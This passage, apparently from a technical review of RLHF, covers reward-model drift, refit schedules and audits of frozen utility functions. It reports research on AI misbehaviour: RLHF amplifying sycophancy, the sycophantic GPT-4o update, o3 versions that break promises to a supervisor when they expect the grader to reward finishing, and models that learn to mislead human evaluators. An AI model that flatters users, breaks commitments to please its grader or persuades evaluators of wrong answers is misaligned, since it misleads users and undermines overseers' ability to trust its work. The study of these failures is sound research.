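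The study was small, and each session lasted about an hour. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants kept adapting them to the outputs. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people added criteria about formatting and readability after seeing some answers. It raises the question of whether such changes are genuine or just reactions to those particular answers. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) accepts criteria drift as a fact about users and presents a scoring tool designed around it.

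It is unclear whether the changes are genuine, which matters to developers who plan to collect grades again. The two participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have learned what they needed, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes. If they got used to the mistakes, their earlier standard was better, and refitting the function to their later grades would make it worse.

### When people become harder to please

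The largest test of changing standards, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), analysed 1,260,967 blind Chatbot Arena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. Voters could pick an answer, call a tie or say that both answers were bad. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17.1%. The share rose at a similar rate when the team compared each voter only with themselves, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. Controlling for prompt language, content and difficulty barely changed the result.

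Voters' choices between the two answers were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, with a standard error of 0.13 points a month. This stability favours a function fitted to comparisons. If rising standards lower the value of every answer by the same amount, the Bradley-Terry model's predictions don't change, so a function fitted in 2023 could still rank answers correctly in 2024. Thumbs-up labels and fixed pass marks would go out of date, because they depend on what counted as good enough at the time.

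The stability of choices is a coarse result, though, because voters could have started to prefer shorter answers without changing how often the stronger model won. The data contain no text that would reveal such a shift. The stronger model's share also fell during 2023, when there were few votes.

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. Their ratings of its overall quality were only moderately consistent (intraclass correlation of 0.59), but the importance they gave to originality, feasibility and other qualities was stable. The team also tuned an AI evaluator to the first ratings and used it to choose new ideas. These seemed better than the first set, but the improvement disappeared once the team corrected for the change in how the researchers rated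 the repeated idea.

The team concludes that tuning to one snapshot of human judgement gives only temporary gains. The data also fit a simpler explanation, that raters were slightly more generous the second time and the tuning never helped much. On average, almost three of the six ideas in the second set had also been in the first, which left little room for improvement. The repeated idea's average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, but the increase was not statistically significant.

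There is better evidence that comparisons themselves can go out of date. For *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in several sessions over up to two weeks. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answer to a repeated pair about 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the choice was hard. The team fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's answers from one session and tested it on later sessions. For the 153 least consistent people, the model's error grew with the number of questions since fitting, and the growth was statistically significant in three of four tests. Random inconsistency alone would not have made the error grow, so the way these people chose had probably changed.

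Some participants in the study came to rely more on the factor that mattered most to them. They may have reached a clearer view, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone can't show which happened, even though developers would want to follow the first kind of change and ignore the second.

The learned function can also become outdated when circumstances change. If labellers preferred an answer because it described the tax rules correctly, the function may keep rewarding answers that describe the old rules after those rules change.

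Developers can try to update a prompted judge's standard by rewriting its instructions, without collecting new labels. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested whether judges follow such changes by reversing the criteria for 1,000 health conversations while keeping the answers the same. Every verdict should have flipped, but only 16.8% did for answers from Gemma and 32.2% for answers from LLaMA. This is an extreme test because many of the reversed criteria would reward bad medical advice, and judges may follow milder changes more often.

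### How training enlarges a small bias

Training can turn a slight preference in the labels into a dominant behavior. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze this effect for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Their argument starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales.

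Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with a user's mistake. Let M₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over those answers, and M₀ the average over answers that correct the mistake. Adding up the new probabilities in each group and dividing one total by the other gives

new odds of agreeing = p / (1 − p) · M₁ / M₀

Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time, so it scores 0.2 higher. If the starting model agrees 30% of the time and β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4 and the trained policy agrees 76% of the time. With β at 0.05, it agrees 96% of the time. A starting model that agreed once in 1,000 answers would still agree less than 1% of the time with β at 0.1, because training has so few agreeing answers to reinforce.

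Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreeing with a user who suggests or defends a wrong answer to a factual question. For each of many such prompts, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

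The bias in this example comes from the raters. Asking them again in every round would give the same 55%, unless seeing so much agreement changed their minds. Here the fitted function matches their choices exactly, but not what they would want on reflection.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous". It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

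The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. Another change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, tests on fixed datasets generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. The small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

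OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The episode shows that a mixture of reward signals can push a policy towards a fault that experienced people notice but standard tests miss. The thumbs ratings came from people, and the trial used human judgements of the new model's own replies, so the developers weren't relying on old preferences instead of asking people. But users rated only one reply or a short period of use, and a supportive reply can be pleasant at the time but unhelpful in the long run. More feedback of the same kind would probably have made the problem worse.

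We also can't tell from it how much harm comes from fitting a function only once. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and reported no training run that differed only in how often people supplied new labels. It also didn't explain in its May account how often it refits its primary reward signal.

### Policies that aim at the grader

So far the policy has only drifted towards whatever scored well. A more capable policy may also form beliefs about what its grader (the process that scores its answers) rewards, and act on those beliefs. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

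Behaviour alone can't reveal such a motive when the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool during a coding task that it couldn't finish without that tool.

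| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward. A second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify records, had a similar result. The team also used harmless questions of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and tested conflicts between the grader and each of users, leadership and European law. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader during training, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

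This evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and training on invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. The documents described a grader that scored code automatically. Højmark and colleagues count a reward model as a grader, but they didn't test whether a policy trained on a fitted utility function behaves the same way.

If the policy learns to produce whatever the grader rewards, new human comparisons would correct only part of the problem. Refitting the utility function would change what the grader rewards, but the policy would follow the new function just as it followed the old one. It could also do well in a human evaluation if it recognised the evaluation as another grader.

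### What developers give up

If developers drop the later human rounds, they lose the chance to correct new faults during training, such as the opening compliments in the earlier example. A final check is a weaker safeguard because it measures faults and improvements together. Suppose a new habit of flattery lowers the trained policy's win rate against the previous one by 10 points, and better reasoning raises it by 15. The trained policy then wins 55% of comparisons, and developers may release it without noticing the flattery.

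Developers also can't tell from the fitted function whether any answer is good enough. Bradley-Terry scores only rank answers relative to one another, so one of the 16 candidates comes out best even when people would reject them all. Arena voters can mark both answers as bad. Developers also can't use a frozen function to detect when people begin to weigh length against detail differently, because its scores stay the same.

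Finally, developers lose the ability to trace a ranking to a person. They can look up who made a human comparison, under which instructions and sometimes with what comment. A fitted score depends on all the comparisons at once, so no particular person decided that one new answer beats another. Ordinary RLHF already weakens this link, because a function does most of the scoring within each round. But after five rounds of human comparisons, developers can at least find people's judgements of text much like the final policy's, while after a single round the closest judgements they can find are of the starting model's text.

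Developers can use this link to find a careless labeller or a badly worded instruction. It is less useful for learning why someone chose an answer, because people in the choice-blindness experiment readily defended choices they had not made.

### Advantages of a fixed score

Unlike people, a frozen function gives the same answer the same score every time. The raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* changed many of their judgements after only three days. A frozen function therefore lets developers compare a policy from January with one from June by the same standard.

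Human judgements of a model can shift even when the model hasn't changed. On Arena, "both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of 18 frequently judged models, so anyone tracking those votes would have concluded that 17 unchanged models had got worse. Chen and colleagues reduced this false decline from 1.40 points a month to 0.19 by using votes on other unchanged models as a reference. Even a project that keeps collecting human comparisons therefore needs a fixed reference. A frozen utility function can serve as one, as long as its consistency isn't taken as evidence that it is accurate.

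Developers can also inspect a fixed score much more thoroughly than they can question a group of labellers. Scoring another 128 answers to a prompt takes little compute, so Shapira and colleagues could measure the bias towards agreement prompt by prompt. They also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing this bias, which subtracts β · log( M₁ / M₀ ) from the score of every agreeing answer whenever that amount is positive. In the earlier example the amount is 0.2, exactly the advantage agreement had. The correction needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues prove the result but don't train a policy with the correction.

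Human judgement can also be less accurate than the score. *Plausibility as Failure*, a 2025 study of how people evaluate language models, found that evaluators judged dense answers with many references to be high quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training on an imperfect reward taught models to persuade human evaluators even when the models' answers were wrong.

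The same study also trained models on a perfect reward, which they earned only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, this reward gave the models no incentive to explain their answers well, and evaluators who found the explanations unconvincing often marked themselves as unsure.

For questions with checkable answers, a fixed rule can be a better guide than repeated human approval. A fitted utility function doesn't automatically have this advantage, because it learns people's mistakes along with their preferences.

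## Asking people once, periodically or continuously

Fresh human comparisons can correct a utility function, but they cost money and hold up training, so developers have to decide how often to collect them. There are three basic schedules:

- One fitting: people compare text from the starting model, and developers fit the function and keep it frozen until training ends.
- Periodic refits: the policy trains against a frozen function for a while, then people compare its new text and developers refit the function.
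- Continuous updates: people compare a small batch of the latest text, developers adjust the function and the policy slightly, and the next batch follows at once.

The names for these schedules vary between papers. Ye and colleagues use "iterative" only for large batches, while Bai and colleagues call their weekly refits "online", a word that others use for continuous updates. The schedules also differ greatly in practice. Five rounds of 20,000 comparisons need five fittings, but the same 100,000 comparisons in batches of 64 need about 1,560 updates, each of which has to wait for people to answer.

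The rate of labelling can vary during training. Christiano and colleagues made it inversely proportional to the training time so far, so each doubling of training time brought the same number of new labels. Ziegler and colleagues collected an initial batch, then three quarters of the remaining labels in the first half of training. Both schedules collect more labels early, when the utility function is least accurate, but keep some for text that appears late in training.

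### Early experiments

In one test on simulated robots and Atari games, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, with labels computed from the true score. The learned utility function captured only part of what earned points, and the agents exploited what it missed. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so they repeated the same volley indefinitely. The team concluded that feedback has to be interleaved with training.

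That conclusion may be too strong for language models. The Atari agents began with random play, so the earliest clips showed almost nothing resembling good play. A language model already writes fluent text before preference training, so the first batch of comparisons usually includes some decent answers.

Ziegler and colleagues found that the need for new labels depended on the task. For continuing a book passage in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, fitting the reward model once on 5,000 labels worked as well as collecting the same number continuously. People preferred the continuously trained model's text 50% of the time for cheerfulness and 52% for description. For summaries, with 60,000 labels each, they preferred the continuously trained model 64% of the time on Reddit posts (the paper's introduction gives 71%) and 65% on news articles. The model trained with a reward model fitted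 only once often wrote inaccurate summaries.

The style tasks were easier. A pretrained network can learn to recognise cheerful text from very few examples, and labels beyond 5,000 hardly helped. The team also kept the policy within 6 to 10 nats of the starting model, so its output couldn't move far from the text people had compared.

The summarisation result is less certain than it looks from the percentages. On Reddit posts, a continuously trained model with 60,000 labels won only 40% of comparisons against one with 30,000. More labels shouldn't make a model worse, so single training runs can evidently differ by this much. Even with continuous labelling, labellers preferred the first three sentences of the source to the best model's summary, by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news.

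Continuous collection was also hard to run. Data gathering, fitting and policy training depended on one another, so a bug in one stopped all three. By the time the labelling firm identified a careless worker, the function might already have been fitted to that person's answers. Ziegler and colleagues decided to collect data in periodic batches in future, with the function frozen between them.

### Weekly and monthly refits

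Bai and colleagues ran the best direct test with real people. They fitted one function to about 44,000 comparisons of text from early models and another to an equally large mixture. The mixture had about 15,000 comparisons each from the early models, from early models with the best of several answers selected, and from policies that weekly refits had already improved. They trained a 52-billion-parameter policy on each function with identical settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the one whose function was fitted to the mixture.

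Most studies lack this equal-sized comparison, which shows that labels on newer text can be more useful than further labels on old text. It doesn't quite show that a project with only 44,000 labels should spread them out over time, because the improved policies that wrote the newer text had learned from other human comparisons. Producing the mixture therefore required more labels than it contained.

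Meta also collected comparisons every week for its Llama 2 chat models, more than 1.4 million in total. *Llama 2* (2023) states that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" without samples from the latest policy, and recommends gathering new ones before each round of training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with new human labels. Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far but used only the latest batches for DPO.

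A later Meta project measured how quickly a learned utility function goes out of date. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays fictional characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators compared replies by how engaging they were. The team added each new batch of comparisons to the old ones, refitted the function, and tested every version of the function on every batch. The table gives the share of comparisons that each version of the function ranked as the annotators did, for conversations taken from existing logs.

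| Function's latest data | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

A function that was right 72.5% of the time in September was right only 57.2% of the time on the next batch, less than a month later. When annotators chatted with the model live, functions fitted to earlier data were right 50% to 55% of the time, little better than guessing. Refitting restored accuracy each time without reducing it on older batches.

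Surprisingly, the September function in the table lost about 15 points at once and then hardly got worse, rather than declining steadily as the policy moved away. It is also surprising that the October refit didn't help at all with November. Nie and colleagues suggest that each batch contains fairly distinct preferences. The users' conversations and the product's features were changing along with the policy, so not all of the loss comes from training. A function may also learn peculiarities of a batch, such as which models wrote the replies, which would inflate its accuracy on that batch. Even so, a developer of a similar product couldn't safely assume that a function would stay accurate through several versions.

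### Four rounds with a gold model

Wolf and colleagues studied what developers should do with old comparisons, old utility functions and old policies when they refit the utility function. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy on utility functions of 70 or 160 million parameters. In each of four rounds, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled answers to 1,000 instructions. The KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.0001), so it did little to prevent over-optimisation. They ran most configurations eight times with different random seeds.

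| What developers carry over | Options tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Newest only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all of them pooled | Pooling worked best |
| Utility functions | Newest only, the average score of all, the lowest score of all, or one function with averaged weights | Little difference with small functions; average and lowest scores came close to pooling with larger ones |
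| Policy | Return to the starting model, continue from the latest policy, or start between the two | Returning to the starting model was most reliable |

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from the starting model. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the starting model still had a positive gold score at that distance. The gap between fitted and gold scores narrowed with each round, but the gains flattened after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four.

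Pooling comparisons across rounds makes it hard to separate the benefit of newer text from the benefit of more data, because the last function learned from 4,000 comparisons and the first from only 1,000. Gao and colleagues had found 1,000 too few for a reward model to learn much, so the larger number could explain much of the improvement. But functions fitted only to the newest 1,000 comparisons also did much better in the fourth round than in the first, and that improvement must have come from the newer text. Wolf and colleagues had no run with 4,000 comparisons of the starting model's text, so we can't tell from their experiment whether a larger first collection would have done as well as four rounds.

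Refitting the utility function didn't fix policies that were already over-optimised. When each round continued from the latest policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Long training had made its answers less varied, so even an improved utility function had few good alternatives to reinforce. When each round instead started from a point between the latest policy and the initial model, results improved steadily on average, but the most badly over-optimised runs still didn't recover.

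This matters to developers who skip human rounds and discover the damage late. They can collect comparisons of the bad text, add them to the old ones and refit the utility function, but they should then train again from the starting model, which loses the computing time but keeps all the labels. Bai and colleagues likewise trained a new model at each iteration. The finding that three rounds are enough is harder to apply elsewhere because it was obtained with very small models, few labels and no people.

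### Updates after every 64 choices

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared all three schedules using Gemma, a Google language model with 9 billion parameters. They collected one choice between two answers for each of 200,000 training prompts. They simulated these choices with a reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and fitted to real human feedback. They sampled each choice using Bradley-Terry probabilities, so the labels were noisy like people's. They also used this reward model to compare the final policies with the starting model on 1,000 new prompts, so the results have the usual weakness of experiments with simulated people.

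| Method | When the function changes | Which answers the simulator compares |
|---|---|---|
| One fitting | Once, after all the choices | Two random answers from the starting model |
| Periodic refits | After every 400 batches of 64 | Two random answers from the latest policy |
| Continuous updates | After every batch of 64 | Two random answers out of 16 from the current policy |
| Continuous updates with exploration | After every batch of 64 | The two answers out of 16 whose ranking is least certain |

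To measure uncertainty, the exploration method adds 100 small networks to the utility function, each with different random starting weights. For every pair of the 16 answers, it computes how much the 100 predictions of which answer would win vary, and submits the pair with the highest variance.

With fewer than 20,000 choices, the exploration method matched one fitting on 200,000. This tenfold saving is a measured result. The paper also mentions a 1,000-fold saving, which is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to the win rates of each method:

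w(n) = 1 − ½ · (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of choices and a and b are constants for each method. Extending the curves, they predict that a million choices with exploration would match a billion with one fitting. Their data end at 200,000, so this extends one curve fivefold and the other 5,000-fold. For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 choices to 1,000-fold at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the exploration method, and must stay so far beyond the data. The formula also assumes that both win rates would eventually approach 100%. If one fitting levels off sooner, no number of labels would make it catch up, and a ratio of labels would mean nothing.

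Even the tenfold saving comes only partly from the schedule, because the continuous methods also used a different update rule. In the basic rule, each answer in a pair gets a training signal equal to its predicted chance of winning minus one half. If one answer has a 70% chance, its signal is +0.2 and the other's is −0.2. Continuous training with this rule improved the policy for a while, but then the policy collapsed. Adding a small positive constant, called an "affirmative nudge", to both signals prevented the collapse. Using an earlier checkpoint or a lower learning rate also avoided it, but with worse results.

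The continuous methods had other advantages. They trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 answers as well as on the pair the simulator had judged, and they used extra unlabeled prompts. The method that fitted the function once used only random pairs, so it was a weaker version of the frozen-function loop described earlier. Asghari and colleagues tuned each method separately, which makes the comparison fairer, but some of the gap may come from these differences.

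Comparing the periodic method with fitting once shows the effect of the schedule more clearly, because both used the same update rule and paired answers in the same way. The periodic method did much better with large numbers of choices. But it first refitted after 400 batches, or 25,600 choices, so at 20,000 it was still identical to fitting once. The study therefore supports refitting about every 25,000 choices in a large project. It can't show whether a project with only 20,000 choices should divide them into rounds.

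Asghari and colleagues also tried training the policy directly on the choices, without a utility function. This worked somewhat better than fitting a utility function once, but much worse than updating one continuously. A learned function is therefore useful even when fresh judgements are always available.

Continuous updates would be awkward with real labellers. Collecting 20,000 choices in batches of 64 takes 313 batches. A firm that delivers labels once a week would take six years. Labellers on call who returned every batch within ten minutes would take about 52 hours, and the processors would be idle for most of that time.

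### Choosing which pairs people label

Developers can also reduce the number of human comparisons needed for each refit by asking only about the most informative pairs, a method called active selection. Researchers disagree about which pairs are most informative. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) selects pairs with nearly equal utility, while *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) introduces two methods that favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality.

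The Bradley-Terry model gives a statistical reason to ask people about near-ties. In this model, the information that one choice gives about a difference in utility is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of choosing the first answer. This is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.09 for a pair that splits 90 to 10, so the even pair is almost three times as informative. However, two answers may look even because they say the same thing. In an example from Asghari and colleagues, a prompt asks whether a passage is positive or negative. Comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." would add almost no information to the learned function, whereas comparing "positive" with "Neutral." would show which reading people accept. Their variance measure picks the second pair because the 100 networks' predictions differ on it.

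Pairs with a large gap in quality are more useful when developers train a policy directly on them, because they give the policy a clearer example to follow. They help less with correcting a utility function, which probably ranks them correctly already.

Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to select which comparisons people make. Christiano and colleagues chose clips on which several fitted functions disagreed, and on some tasks this did worse than choosing at random. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) used a method based on Swiss tournaments, which match competitors with similar records in each round, and added an estimate of how informative each match would be. This method beat the others they tested when labels were scarce.

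*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) found almost no benefit from selecting which pairs to label during continuous DPO training. The study tested policies of up to 7 billion parameters on helpfulness, harmlessness and instruction following, with AI judges labelling the pairs. The selection method first picked the prompts on which the policy was least certain what to write, then the pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implied score. With the same number of labels, policies trained this way won no more often than those trained on randomly selected pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

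Active selection did prevent some failures. When a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained for harmlessness with one of the judges, random selection lowered its average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 points because a few runs collapsed, while active selection left the score unchanged. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, which favours pairs on which the policy already has a firm preference. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the gains from exploration methods, which select for uncertainty.

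### Cheaper updates

Refitting from scratch on all the comparisons is slow if it happens often. Five rounds of 20,000 new comparisons each require processing 300,000 in total, because each round goes through the earlier ones again. Refitting after each of 313 batches of 64 would bring the total to about 3.1 million for only 20,000 labels. One-pass updating adjusts the function using only the new batch, so the computation per update stays the same as the data grow.

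*Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) develops such a method and compares it with the standard maximum-likelihood fit on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset with about 64,000 prompts. The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to convert each prompt and answer into 4,096 numbers. One-pass updates reduce computation but not the number of labels needed, so they matter most when people are asked continuously. Keeping the old comparisons is still useful, because developers who later find a careless labeller can remove that person's answers and refit. One-pass updates alone give them no simple way to undo what the function has learned from those answers.

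Developers can also refresh the prompts without asking people anything. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one on recent users' conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with earlier versions. In a test on real users, depth of engagement was 10.6% higher with the copy trained on recent conversations. Developers can also avoid collecting new labels by giving more weight to old labels on text that resembles the current text, though the evidence for this is weak.

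### Auditing a frozen function

Developers who fit a utility function once can check it periodically against new human comparisons, which takes far fewer labels than refitting it. At each check, people compare pairs of the current policy's continuations without seeing the scores, and developers count how often the function's scores match their choices.

Suppose agreement is 75% at the start, and developers want to detect a fall to 70%. The standard formula for the number of pairs needed in each period is

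n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. With p₁ = 0.75 and p₂ = 0.70, the bracket is 0.1875 + 0.21 = 0.3975. Dividing by 0.0025 gives 159, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 1,250 pairs, though detecting a smaller fall takes many more.

| Fall in agreement | Pairs needed in each period |
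|---|---|
| 75% to 65% | about 330 |
| 75% to 70% | about 1,250 |
| 75% to 73% | about 7,500 |

In the earlier example with five rounds, the full loop used 100,000 comparisons, while fitting the utility function once used 20,000. Developers could hold out 1,250 of those 20,000 as a baseline and collect 1,250 new ones before each of the four later rounds. The audits would add 5,000 comparisons, a small part of the 80,000 saved, and bring the total to 25,000. If each of the four tests had a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 20%. Keeping that overall risk at 5% would take about 1,770 comparisons per period instead of 1,250.

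The choice of pairs matters as much as the number. If the loop trains on the function's best and worst continuations, the audit should use those pairs, both in the baseline and later. Random pairs can hide a serious bias, as with the judge that favoured bulleted summaries. Each pair should come from a different prompt, since several pairs from one prompt are not independent evidence.

Agreement can fall even if the function hasn't got worse, because a policy's answers become more alike as it improves, and people find them harder to rank. In the Llama 2 project, close calls became more common in later batches. Its helpfulness function agreed with people on 80.7% of pairs where they had a strong preference and 54.7% where they had almost none. If the share of nearly even pairs rose from 50% to 70%, and people had a strong preference on all the rest, overall agreement would fall from 67.7% to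 62.5% even if the function stayed the same. Bai and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a function fitted to text from all stages of their project. It was right on 74% of test pairs from the early models but only 67% from the latest policies.

To separate the two causes, developers can have a second person judge every audit pair. If people also agree with each other less often, the pairs have probably become harder. If people agree with each other as often as before but the function matches their choices less often, the function needs a refit. Counting the baseline, this adds 6,250 judgements and brings the total to 31,250, less than a third of the number in the full loop. Collecting several opinions also helps because single labels can be too noisy to reveal a real difference. Nie and colleagues found that fitting raised their function's accuracy by about one point at most on pairs labelled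 by one person, but by about four on pairs where three people agreed.

Between audits, developers can watch for disagreement between two functions fitted to different data. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, fitted a function to each half and trained the policy on only one. The two scores rose together until about 150,000 training samples and then diverged. Nie and colleagues had a similar warning before a failed release. One function scored the new version's replies higher than the old version's 70.7% of the time, while a function fitted to other data did so only 43.7% of the time. After release, users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. This check needs no new labels, but it can't reveal a mistake that both functions share.

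If an audit finds a real fall in accuracy, developers can add its 1,250 pairs to the fitting data, but these are too few to replace a proper refresh. For that, developers need to collect a larger batch of comparisons on current text, refit the function on all the data, and run training again from the starting model. They also need to set aside new pairs for the next audit, because a function will look more accurate than it is on pairs it has already learned from.
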